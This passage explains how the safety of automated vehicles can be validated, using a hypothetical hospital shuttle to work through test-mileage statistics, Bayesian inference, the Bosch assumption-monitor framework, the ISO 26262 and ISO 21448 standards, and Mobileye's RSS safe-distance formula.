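| To show a 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The town's shuttle would cover about 55,000 miles a year if it averaged 10 mph for 15 hours a day. It would need 5,000 years to cover the 275 million miles, 71 years to reach the injury figure and 29 years to reach the crash figure. These targets are also wrong for the shuttle because they come from all American traffic, including motorcycles and motorways. A comparison with minibuses on similar streets would be fairer, but there are far fewer data for it. The national rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

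In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Jones (2025) called the resulting estimate of centuries of test driving silly because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. A fleet of that size is no longer a trial, and its passengers and the people around it would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

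By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained operators on board. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, announced in 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it has kept expanding. That is far above the table's figure for injuries without a failure, but a real fleet does have injuries, so the larger figures in the lower rows apply. For deaths, a large operator can now realistically drive about 275 million miles, but the 11 billion needed to show a modest improvement is still remote. Comparisons of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers therefore rely mostly on injuries.

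### What earlier evidence adds

The zero-failure formula uses only the results of the shuttle's trial. A council would also have design reviews, track tests and the maker's record with other vehicles. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the trial. From this evidence, the council first states how probable it thinks each failure rate is, which is called the prior. It then updates those probabilities with the trial results.

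Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no idea what the failure rate λ is and treats every value from zero upwards as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over all values of λ gives

P(no failure for a further t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

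When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A shuttle that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. A system must run for a billion hours without a failure before an observer can give it an even chance of doing so for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, because engineers nearly always know something about a system before testing it. They therefore also consider an observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, this observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from earlier beliefs.

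Those beliefs need evidence too, and a good record with the same development method provides less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next project fails is still one in twelve. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure this.

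Strigini later worked with Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others on conservative Bayesian inference. Few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. The method needs only a few beliefs that they can defend, and fills in the remaining probabilities in the way least favourable to the system.

For example, suppose a developer has good reasons to be 90% sure that its cars cause deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate, but cannot say how likely any particular higher rate is. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the cars' rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate. The developer then needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If it had been only 50% sure at the start, it would need about 300 million miles,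 slightly more than the formula that ignores earlier evidence gives.

Good earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, provided that it justifies the 90% figure. A developer who based that figure on simulated pedestrians walking at no more than 2 m/s would bring the old misleading argument into the new calculation. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini wrote that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people could justify beforehand.

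### Whether the miles represent the future

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. For the town, miles on the loop are the most relevant, but they accumulate slowly, and a trial from April to September would include no wet leaves.

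Even a trial in the right place can miss rare events. If a wheelchair rolls into the shuttle's path once in five years on average, a one-year trial has an 82% chance of including no such event. In that case the trial would still be fair, since nobody deliberately excluded wheelchairs, but its clean result would not show how the shuttle responds to a wheelchair.

When the software changes, the strict rule is to start counting again, because the earlier miles were driven with a different program. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a test that permits no failures. If a dangerous behaviour occurs before the end, the system fails, and depending on how severe the behaviour could be, the developer must change the system and begin a new test. The developer may not simply drive further with the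 same system, because repeated extensions would let too many unsafe systems pass by luck.

Developers of automated cars change their software often, so resetting the mileage count after every change would leave very few miles for any one version. To keep counting the earlier miles, a developer has to argue that the change could not have made anything important worse. That argument requires an analysis of the software, which needs the kind of description that the road trial was supposed to make unnecessary.

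Changes in the world cause the same difficulty, and nobody announces them. In his exchange with Jones, Strigini agreed that the assumption of an unchanging car in an unchanging world is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because if a developer has too few miles to support a claim even when all of them count, the claim is certainly too strong. He and his colleagues have since extended their method to allow for changes in the car or its use.

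Simulation may make it possible to repeat millions of test miles after every change. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But they point out that these tests raise other doubts, such as whether the testing software reproduces real conditions and correctly recognises a failure.

### Dividing the task

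Accidents are rare partly because several things have to go wrong together, and some of these happen often enough to count. An appendix to ISO 21448, a standard for dangers that arise from the way a system was specified and not from a breakdown, uses this to reduce the mileage. It starts from an acceptable rate of harm and works back to an acceptable rate of the behaviour that leads to the harm:

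rate of harm = rate of behaviour × P(exposure) × P(loss of control) × P(injury)

Suppose the town accepts one passenger injury per million miles from unnecessary hard braking. Someone is standing in the aisle during one in five of these stops, one standing passenger in ten fails to hold on and falls, and half of those who fall are hurt. One stop in 100 therefore causes an injury, so the town can accept one unnecessary hard stop per 10,000 miles. The zero-failure formula then requires 30,000 miles without such a stop, which the shuttle could drive in seven months. Testing directly for injuries would require three million miles and take 55 years.

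The saving depends on the three probabilities, and Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise how the standard obtains them. The standard's example takes them as known from field data, although they can depend on the system under test. If the town took its one-in-ten figure from ordinary city buses, it would underestimate how many hospital patients fall. If the true figure were one in two, the acceptable rate would drop to one hard stop per 50,000 miles, and the seven-month test would be five times too short. Even exposure can depend on the vehicle. For example, a car that takes motorways more often will meet more lorries.

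Putze and colleagues also object that the example considers only one behaviour, while the same injury can have several causes. A passenger may fall when the shuttle swerves as well as when it brakes, and the limit of one injury per million miles has to cover both. They propose adding up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a behaviour B and a hazardous event E that could lead to the harm H:

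P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Each vertical bar means "given", so P(B | T) is the probability of the behaviour once the triggering condition is present. One of their examples is a sheet of ice on the roof of a lorry. The falling ice can injure the occupants of a car behind, either because the car is following too closely or because the car reacts badly when the ice falls. The sum must include both routes, and the developer has to justify every probability in it for that particular car.

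The formula is sounder than the one in the standard, but it gives an upper limit only if the list includes every way that harm occurs. If nobody thought of a wheelchair rolling down the slope, for example, the sum leaves out that risk. Road testing was attractive because nobody had to list the dangers in advance. The decomposition shortens the test but loses part of that advantage.

Betschinske and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways of reducing the driving, including this one. Another divides the dangerous behaviour itself into steps. An emergency brake activates without cause when the software falsely predicts a collision, but many false predictions do not lead to braking. Developers can therefore count the false predictions, which are more frequent, and estimate separately how often one leads to braking. Each estimate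 has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence guarantee only 95% confidence in the result. Developers might reduce the driving further by reusing recordings from older cars, but they would first have to show that the new car produces false predictions in the same pattern.

Some of the other approaches depend on assumptions that failed in cases described earlier. Testing redundant sensor systems separately reduces the mileage needed only if the developer can show that the systems don't fail together, or can model how often they do. Betschinske and colleagues rated each approach on threats to its validity and on what is still missing before anyone can use it, though they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They found that every approach had a gap or some other substantial weakness and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

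Another way to shorten the test is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for the shuttle might be a simple emergency brake with its own sensor, which would let the town accept a less reliable driving program. The developer would then have to show that the brake and the program seldom fail together.

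## The condition Bosch proposed to check instead

No affordable trial can show by itself that the emergency brake and the driving program seldom fail together, so the developer has to argue for it. Poddey and colleagues propose a fixed form for such arguments. Nobody can inspect cond1, which requires the engineers' model to fit the real shuttle and the real shuttle to be valid. They therefore replace it with cond2, a condition on documents and measurements that people can examine:

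cond2: ∀i ∃ Repᵢ : evArgᵢ complies with Qcᵢ

Here i is the level of detail, from the general idea of a hospital shuttle down to its code and settings. At every level the engineers need a complete representation (Rep), and the evidence and arguments in it (evArg) must meet stated quality criteria (Qc).

Cond2 no longer refers to the real shuttle or the set of valid systems, so an assessor could check whether it holds by going through files. How much the town can learn from the result about the shuttle on the street depends on what those files must contain.

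### The eight parts of a representation

Poddey and colleagues require each description to have eight parts. The table gives these parts for the description in which the shuttle's engineers decide how wide a roadside strip the software should monitor.

| Part | Symbol | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Model of purpose, context and vehicle | T̄ | People cross on foot or in wheelchairs. The shuttle watches six metres to either side and stops from 15 mph in 9.4 metres |
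| Constraints | Cr | The shuttle must keep enough room to stop before anyone in its path or heading for it |
| Assumptions | A | Nobody comes off the pavement faster than 2 m/s |
| Assumption monitors | ΔT̄mon | A roadside sensor on the hospital slope reports anyone moving faster than 2 m/s |
| Constraint monitors | Crmon | The shuttle logs the room left after each stop and raises an alarm if it is under a metre |
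| Recovery and degradation strategies | recDegStrat | Slow down until the slope is clear, then resume. If the alarm continues, pull over and call the remote operator |
| Evidence-based arguments | evArg | Speeds measured on every pavement along the loop, track tests at those speeds, a review by hospital porters |
| Quality criteria | Qc | At least three months of measurements per slope, and a reviewer from outside the design team |

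If engineers wrote only the first row, the speed of 2 m/s would stay inside a calculation, where few people would notice it. Writing all eight parts requires someone to argue for that speed and a sensor to check it. The sensor could then report the first wheelchair that rolls down at 4 m/s, perhaps when no shuttle is near.

Poddey and colleagues want assumption monitors to be "intentionally extrinsic" to the model, so that they don't share its limits. If the shuttle's own software did the counting, it would cover only the six-metre strip, and it might miss fast wheelchairs there if its training data contained none.

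The engineers argue for each representation by comparing it with the one above it, so they have to compare only the top one directly with reality.

### Constraints from unacceptable losses

Poddey and colleagues base the constraints on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when no component has broken, because a controller acts on a wrong model of the thing it controls. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP, gives the example of a controller whose internal model has a car in Park when it is in Reverse.

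The analysis starts with losses, meaning harm to anything that the people concerned value. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The handbook separates the two because engineers control only part of what leads to a loss. At a nuclear plant, for example, they can control whether radioactive material gets out, but not the wind. Similarly, the shuttle's engineers can control how fast it is going when a runaway wheelchair appears, but not the wheelchair.

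To get a constraint, the engineer inverts the hazard:

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the road is hurt | The shuttle is too close to a person to stop in time | The shuttle must keep enough room to stop before anyone in its path or heading for it |
| A passenger is hurt | The shuttle brakes or turns so sharply that standing passengers fall | The shuttle must keep its acceleration within what standing passengers can withstand |

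Other constraints apply after a hazard has occurred. If the shuttle gets too close to a person, it must detect this and act to prevent a collision or reduce the harm.

The handbook advises against naming components or causes in a hazard, and suggests grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. It also warns against the word "unsafe", since an engineer cannot check a rule that the shuttle must not be unsafe. A short list of general constraints is useful in an open context. The first constraint in the table covers a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and anything else nobody has listed, and a councillor can read the whole set in a few minutes.

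Constraints can conflict. If a wheelchair rolls into the road close ahead, the shuttle may have to brake harder than the second constraint allows to avoid it, so somebody has to decide which constraint takes precedence. The shuttle also needs sensors that can detect the wheelchair. Although the constraint itself needs no list of dangers, the equipment that enforces it may depend on one.

### Assumption monitors and degradation strategies

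Assumption monitors also have a forerunner in Leveson's work. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) found that companies had made little progress in decades of looking for general warning signs of accidents, such as a maintenance backlog. She proposed deriving the warning signs from the assumptions behind each system. A presentation published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) divides the assumptions behind accidents into those that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong over time. The 2 m/s limit was wrong from the start, while the recorded speeds of oncoming cars may be right today and wrong after the council opens a bypass. A monitor can reveal either kind of error.

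A failure rate is an assumption too. Leveson cites the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, for which engineers had assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. This was enough to refute the assumption, but a count of failures can warn engineers only after something has failed. Poddey and colleagues prefer monitors that respond before any loss, as the sensor on the slope would.

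Someone has to interpret a monitor's output. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, observes that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint. They don't estimate how likely a failure has become. One fast wheelchair a year and one every morning would both set off the alarm, though they call for different responses. *CUBICS* also notes that even the conditions may be uncertain, for example whether it is raining hard enough to count as rain.

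After an alarm, the shuttle needs a planned response. Recovery brings it back to normal operation, for instance by slowing down until the slope is clear. Degradation gives up some of the shuttle's function to avoid an unacceptable loss. The usual example is a safe stop.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on assumptions, as a collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017 showed. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Navya shuttle carrying seven passengers and an attendant. A lorry was reversing into an alley ahead of it. According to Navya, the shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres, tracked it and began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop three metres from any obstacle. The lorry kept reversing and hit the shuttle.

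Land Line's *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash*, an article in a trucking magazine, quotes the probable cause, which was that the driver had expected the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish his manoeuvre. Three metres is plenty of room in front of a parked lorry, but it was too little here because the lorry was moving. An engineer who plans for a vehicle to stop at that distance should therefore list "the obstacle stays where it is" as an assumption and monitor it.

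### From the first representation to the last

Poddey and colleagues describe the work as a group of algorithms, though people carry out nearly every step. In Algorithm 1, the engineers start with the product idea and derive a high-level goal from it. They set general quality criteria before they have any evidence to judge. They then build a first model, list its assumptions, and work out the unacceptable losses, the constraints, the monitors, the recovery and degradation strategies, and finally the arguments. Each step from the constraints onwards may introduce new assumptions, which the engineers record separately.

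On the hospital loop, the new entries might include the following:

- The constraint on stopping distance assumes that the brakes deliver 2.4 m/s² everywhere on the loop, even on wet leaves.
- An accelerometer that monitors the brakes assumes that the shuttle brakes on the hill often enough for the readings to include wet leaves.
- The plan to pull over after an alarm assumes that every stretch has a safe place to stop.

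Algorithm 2 checks every part of the representation against each of these entries in turn. If stopping on wet leaves takes 12 metres, the model's figure of 9.4 has to change, and the speed on the hill in autumn may have to change too. A seasonal speed limit depends on somebody noticing when the leaves fall, and that assumption becomes another new entry. The engineers repeat the pass until it adds no new entries. Poddey and colleagues call the result self-consistent, which means only that the parts agree with one another.

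Engineers use algorithm 3 to add detail. They can begin its first part, 3a, only when the current representation is self-consistent and its arguments meet the quality criteria. They choose an element, such as the width of the strip, and replace it with something more specific, such as camera angles, while keeping everything else fixed. In the second part, 3b, they add the assumptions, monitors, strategies and arguments that the change requires. If they add new assumptions, they return to algorithm 2, which can call 3b again.

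The process can fail at four points, either because no consistent refinement exists or because the engineers can't make the arguments meet the criteria. They must then look for another solution at the same level and, if they find none, go up one level at a time.

Suppose the roadside sensor detects wheelchairs moving at 4 m/s while the shuttle is still in development. The shuttle needs 2.8 seconds to stop from 15 mph, so the engineers could widen the strip to 11 metres. But the wider strip would include the bus queue and the hospital forecourt, so the shuttle would hardly move. One level up, they could lower the shuttle's speed instead. At 8 mph it stops in 1.5 seconds. A wheelchair covers six metres in that time, so the original strip is wide enough again.

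The lower speed means a new timetable, and the arguments made for 15 mph on that stretch no longer apply. Going up a level always wastes some finished validation work, so Poddey and colleagues advise staying as close as possible to the level that failed. They also suggest examining ready-made parts early to avoid late failures. For example, the engineers would find out which assumptions come with a radar before choosing it, so that they don't design a vehicle that nobody can build or validate.

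### What monitors can and cannot reveal

A shuttle can be valid or invalid, and the engineers' model of it can be right or wrong. Poddey and colleagues show these possibilities in a diagram with overlapping circles for the valid systems, the model and the real system, and a ring around the model for the deviations that monitors cover. The overlaps form eleven numbered regions.

| | Valid | Invalid |
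|---|---|---|
| The real system is as the model describes | 1 | 2 |
| The real system differs, and a monitor covers the difference | 3 | 4 |
| The real system differs, and no monitor covers the difference | 6 | 5 |
| The model includes it, but the real system never gets there | 10 | 8 |
| A monitor covers it, but the real system never gets there | 11 | 9 |
| Neither the model, the monitors nor the real system includes it | 7 | |

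The aim is to make region 1 as large as possible. Engineers can find the faults in region 2 with ordinary tests. Regions 8 to 11 are harmless in themselves, because they contain only expectations and alarms that the real system never meets. Region 7 holds valid designs that nobody used, which may mean a missed improvement or a passenger's unspoken wish that the shuttle doesn't fulfil.

In region 5, the shuttle is invalid and nothing reveals this until an unacceptable loss occurs. Even then, the engineers can't explain the loss with their models. In region 6, the shuttle is valid only by luck, and its tests produce misleading arguments.

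The shuttle with weak brakes and a faulty speed sensor was in region 6 until a mechanic replaced the sensor, which moved it to region 5. An independent accelerometer would have recorded 1.6 m/s² instead of 2.4 on the first hard stop. That would have put the shuttle in region 3, where the engineers could have corrected the brakes before anyone replaced the sensor.

A shuttle can also leave region 6 without any change to the vehicle. Suppose its cameras misjudge widths, so that it passes cyclists at 80 centimetres while the developer's model puts the distance at 1.5 metres. Residents tolerate this until a cyclist dies in another town. The developer may follow the public debate closely and still see no reason to act, because in its model the shuttle already leaves plenty of room.

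Poddey and colleagues write that explicit, monitored assumptions prevent misleading arguments. This is true of the assumptions on the list. For the rest, they say that only observing the real world can reach regions 5 and 6, and they admit that a representative sample of it is hard to observe. Nobody can measure how large those regions are either, so a developer who adds twenty monitors can't say how much of the danger the monitors miss.

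### The double barrier

Poddey and colleagues expect some assumptions to fail, so they also rely on the constraints. If all the assumptions are true, the model and the argument for safety are sound. If some are false, the constraints should still keep the shuttle out of dangerous states. They call this a "double barrier" against unacceptable losses and say that neither half can be perfect.

Suppose a separate radar enforces the stopping constraint on the slope, where the assumption about speed is false, by measuring each object's actual speed of approach. The radar detects the wheelchair six metres from the shuttle's path and applies the brakes at 4.0 m/s². The shuttle stops after 5.6 metres, more than two metres short of the wheelchair's course, so enforcing the constraint has kept the shuttle from hitting the patient despite the engineers' mistake.

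The value of the second barrier depends on how often the same cause defeats both. Say that the assumptions fail in one case in 100 and the constraint in one case in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur together in one case in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that one assumption failure in ten also disables the constraint. The two barriers then fail together in about one case in 1,000:

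0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

A better radar would hardly lower the joint failure rate. Even if the radar failed by itself only once in 1,000 cases, the shared cause would still keep the joint rate at about one in 1,000. These figures are invented, but separately written programs had the same problem when they failed on the same inputs.

The shuttle's two barriers could easily fail from a shared cause. Radars produce false readings, and the supplier might filter out anything on the pavement that seems to move faster than 2 m/s, since the engineers have said that nobody there does. The radar would then discard the wheelchair as noise. In Poddey and colleagues' algorithm, the step that derives constraints from losses can add assumptions, so the algorithm does not guarantee that the barriers are independent. Engineers can check the list of added assumptions for any that support both the model and a constraint,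 since the failure of such an assumption can defeat both barriers.

Leveson describes a case of a safeguard and its warning failing together at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released toxic gas in 1984. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the chemical methyl isocyanate cool. When the plant's staff turned the unit off, most likely to save money, they also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the release had already found alarms and other safety devices that were inadequate or didn't work, and Union Carbide had not made sure they were repaired. Leveson concludes that detection needs a management process that acts on what is found.

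### From cond2 back to cond1

Poddey and colleagues say that cond2 enforces cond1 indirectly, but they do not prove that a system that meets cond2 also meets cond1. If the quality criteria are weak, a system can meet cond2 without meeting cond1. For example, if the criteria accept ten thousand simulated stops as sufficient evidence, the developer can complete all eight parts and satisfy cond2 with a shuttle that hits the wheelchair. To recognise that these criteria are bad, a reviewer has to know something about the hospital slope that is not in the files.

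The repetition in algorithm 2 is also not guaranteed to end, because each assumption needs a monitor and each monitor brings assumptions of its own. The sensor on the slope needs power, calibration and a clear view, and each of these could have its own monitor. In practice the engineers will stop when the remaining assumptions seem too minor to matter, a judgement the algorithm leaves to them.

An empty list of new assumptions may also mean that the engineers have run out of ideas. Leveson reviews psychological research which found that people tend to stop searching once they have found one possible cause, and that they may treat an event as nearly impossible if they can't think of a way for it to happen. Asking a hospital porter to join the review would probably add more assumptions to the list than having the same team search again.

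Much therefore depends on the quality criteria, and Poddey and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed set exists. They know of no unified theory for combining different kinds of evidence, such as a statistical result from road tests and a systematic analysis of the design. The criteria also depend on how much risk society accepts, and that level changes. They add that keeping track of all the fragments of knowledge would need tools well beyond those available in 2019.

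The Bosch paper includes no field trial. Its conference version, *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*, describes the algorithm's main goal as finding violated assumptions. There seems to be no published account of a developer taking a real vehicle through all the steps, so nobody can say how long they take or how many faults they find.

Later researchers have worked on similar ideas, though not necessarily by building on Bosch's algorithms. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds a layer of argument to the design process for automated vehicles, so that developers build the safety argument along with the function. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) requires a "soundness argument", in which developers explain how their methods deal with doubt about the argument as a whole.

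Work on monitors has also continued. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews several methods, including one in which engineers write an assumption about the environment as a formula, then use that formula both to verify the design mathematically and to monitor the system during operation. This ensures that the monitor checks the same assumption the verification relied on, but it doesn't cover assumptions that nobody wrote down.

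*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) covers the measurements used in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, to test whether a safety case still holds. It finds that the founding research on continuously updated safety cases never explained how to define the monitors, connect an alarm to the claim it undermines, or respond to the alarm. For the shuttle, a reading of 4 m/s should prompt somebody to revisit the claim that the shuttle detects people in time to stop, and to decide whether the service may continue.

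### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover

A developer looking for outside criteria will probably turn first to two standards for road vehicles. The current edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The developer defines the system, assesses its hazards and gives them integrity levels, which determine how strict the later requirements are. The first edition, from 2011, applied only to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, but the current one also covers buses and lorries. ISO 26262 would apply, for example, if a sensor in the shuttle's brakes failed and the software didn't detect the failure.

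If the shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag while every part is working, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards from gaps in a specification, from the limits of sensors and algorithms (including machine learning), and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 treats the intended function as safe and deals with departures from it. The six-metre strip is part of the intended function, so a developer could follow ISO 26262 fully without ever questioning the strip.

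Some dangers fall outside both standards. For example, a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks by hackers. ISO 21448 does cover the town's remote operator wherever the operator's actions could lead to a hazard.

Under ISO 21448, the developer identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The developer then looks for insufficiencies in the design and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. After changing the design where necessary, the developer tests it in known scenarios and estimates the risk from unknown ones. Poddey and colleagues argue that the insufficiencies matter more than the triggers. A wheelchair on the hospital slope is one trigger, and a developer could add it to the test list. The insufficiency is the limit of 2 m/s, which would also endanger a child on a scooter.

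They also criticized the draft that preceded the 2022 edition for applying only to driver assistance, where a human supervises the car, and for giving too little support for ongoing validation after release. The 2022 edition addresses at least part of both criticisms. It applies to all levels of driving automation, from assistance with a single task to driving anywhere without a human, and has a new clause on monitoring vehicles in operation. ISO marked ISO 26262 for revision in July 2024 and ISO 21448 in October 2025.

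*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes another difficulty with the standards. An auditor can check that a developer has produced every required document, but the reason those documents demonstrate safety remains implicit. That becomes a problem when an assumption behind the standard no longer holds, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple and don't depend much on the situation. An assurance case makes the reasoning explicit, including how the developer identified the assumptions about the setting and why the list of them should be complete. If the shuttle's safety case cites ISO 21448, the council can ask for that reasoning and for the acceptance criteria the developer chose.

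## Safe-distance rules for automated cars

A constraint such as "keep enough room to stop" is of little use to a car's software until somebody works out how much room is enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked this out for road traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They work at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, and call their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

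"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes rules because it rejects test mileage as a hopeless way to demonstrate safety. It assumes that society will accept no more than one death per billion hours of automated driving. At 30 mph, a developer would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show that its cars meet that limit.

RSS puts five rules of driving into mathematical form. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on right of way, or drive carelessly where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another. The rule about the car in front is the easiest to derive in full.

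### The minimum following distance

Imagine two cars in a single lane. The worst that the front car can reasonably do is brake as hard as possible, and the worst moment for it is while the rear car is accelerating. The formula uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time
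- b_min, the weakest braking the rear car will apply after that
- b_max, the hardest braking the front car will apply

During the response time, the rear car covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b_min to stop, while the front car stops in v_f² ÷ 2b_max. The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max

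If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m before it begins to brake, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.125 m before it stops, while the front car stops in 25 m. The minimum safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, almost the same as the 40 m given by the two-second rule of thumb.

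| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.3 seconds | 34.1 m |
| The front car can brake at 9.8 m/s² (1 g) | 45.0 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 1 m/s², as on ice | 206 m |

The calculation compares only the places where the two cars stop, although they could also collide before then. It is still correct as long as the front car brakes harder than the rear car. In that case, the gap can only grow before the two speeds are equal. After that, the rear car is faster until both have stopped, so the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

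### What the proof guarantees

RSS also defines a "proper response". When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must begin braking at b_min or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary rear car must not set off while the gap is too small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds in this way never hits the car in front. They start from a moment when the gap is safe. If it stays safe, there is no collision. If it becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument then applies to the next stretch of driving. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of these rules, Hasuo (2022) says their main attraction is that the car has to check only present positions and speeds, because the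 proof already covers what happens next.

The proof holds under four conditions:

- The rear car knows the gap and both speeds correctly.
- It responds within ρ, accelerates by no more than a, and then brakes at b_min or harder.
- The front car never brakes harder than b_max.
- The front car doesn't roll backwards. (RSS has a separate formula for cars moving towards each other.)

The guarantee is weaker for traffic as a whole. A car surrounded by others cannot avoid a collision if they all steer into it, and it could avoid such situations only by not driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that a car that follows the rules will not be to blame for a collision.

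Under these rules, a car is responsible for an accident if it departed from the proper response. A car that follows the rules is therefore blameless by definition. The theorem's substantive claim is that if two cars that can see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken a rule, so no such collisions would happen if every car obeyed the rules.

Even the allocation of blame can fail when something blocks the view. Suppose a car is following another on a motorway, and the car in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car. At 30 m/s, a driver who always allowed for this would have to stay at least 45 m back, even with brakes that slow the car at 10 m/s². Many drivers keep a shorter distance, so RSS lets the following car assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is false, the following car may hit the stationary one without being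 responsible, while the car that swerved broke a rule but wasn't in the collision.

Blame is also a different standard from validity, which requires that a system carry no unreasonable risk. In one example from the RSS paper, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing. An approaching car may keep its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. The wheelchair on the hospital slope would be a similar case if the developer gave vehicles priority on that road. The chair enters the road eight metres ahead of a shuttle that needs more than nine to stop. RSS would still require the shuttle to brake harder or swerve if that would help and would not cause another accident. If nothing helped, the shuttle would hit the patient but would not be to blame under RSS, and the council might reasonably refuse to run it at that speed.

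Others have questioned whether RSS assigns blame correctly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a driver may help another road user by departing from the proper response, for example by accelerating to make room for a skidding car. According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), the moment from which to judge a driver's conduct may differ between the two cars when the analysis accounts for delays.

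### When the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes

The second condition of the proof is about the rear car, which its developer ought to know best. Suppose the developer has entered 4 m/s² for its braking, but on a wet road with worn tyres the car can manage only 3 m/s². It needs a gap of 58.8 m but keeps only 40.4 m. Its software compares the gap with its calculated minimum many times a second and finds no violation. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s (23 mph), 1.5 seconds after the front car has stopped.

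The theorem is still true, because it applies only to cars that brake at 4 m/s² or more. The mistake is in the step from "keep enough room to stop" to "keep 40.4 m", so it is the same kind of deductive gap as the shuttle's six-metre strip.

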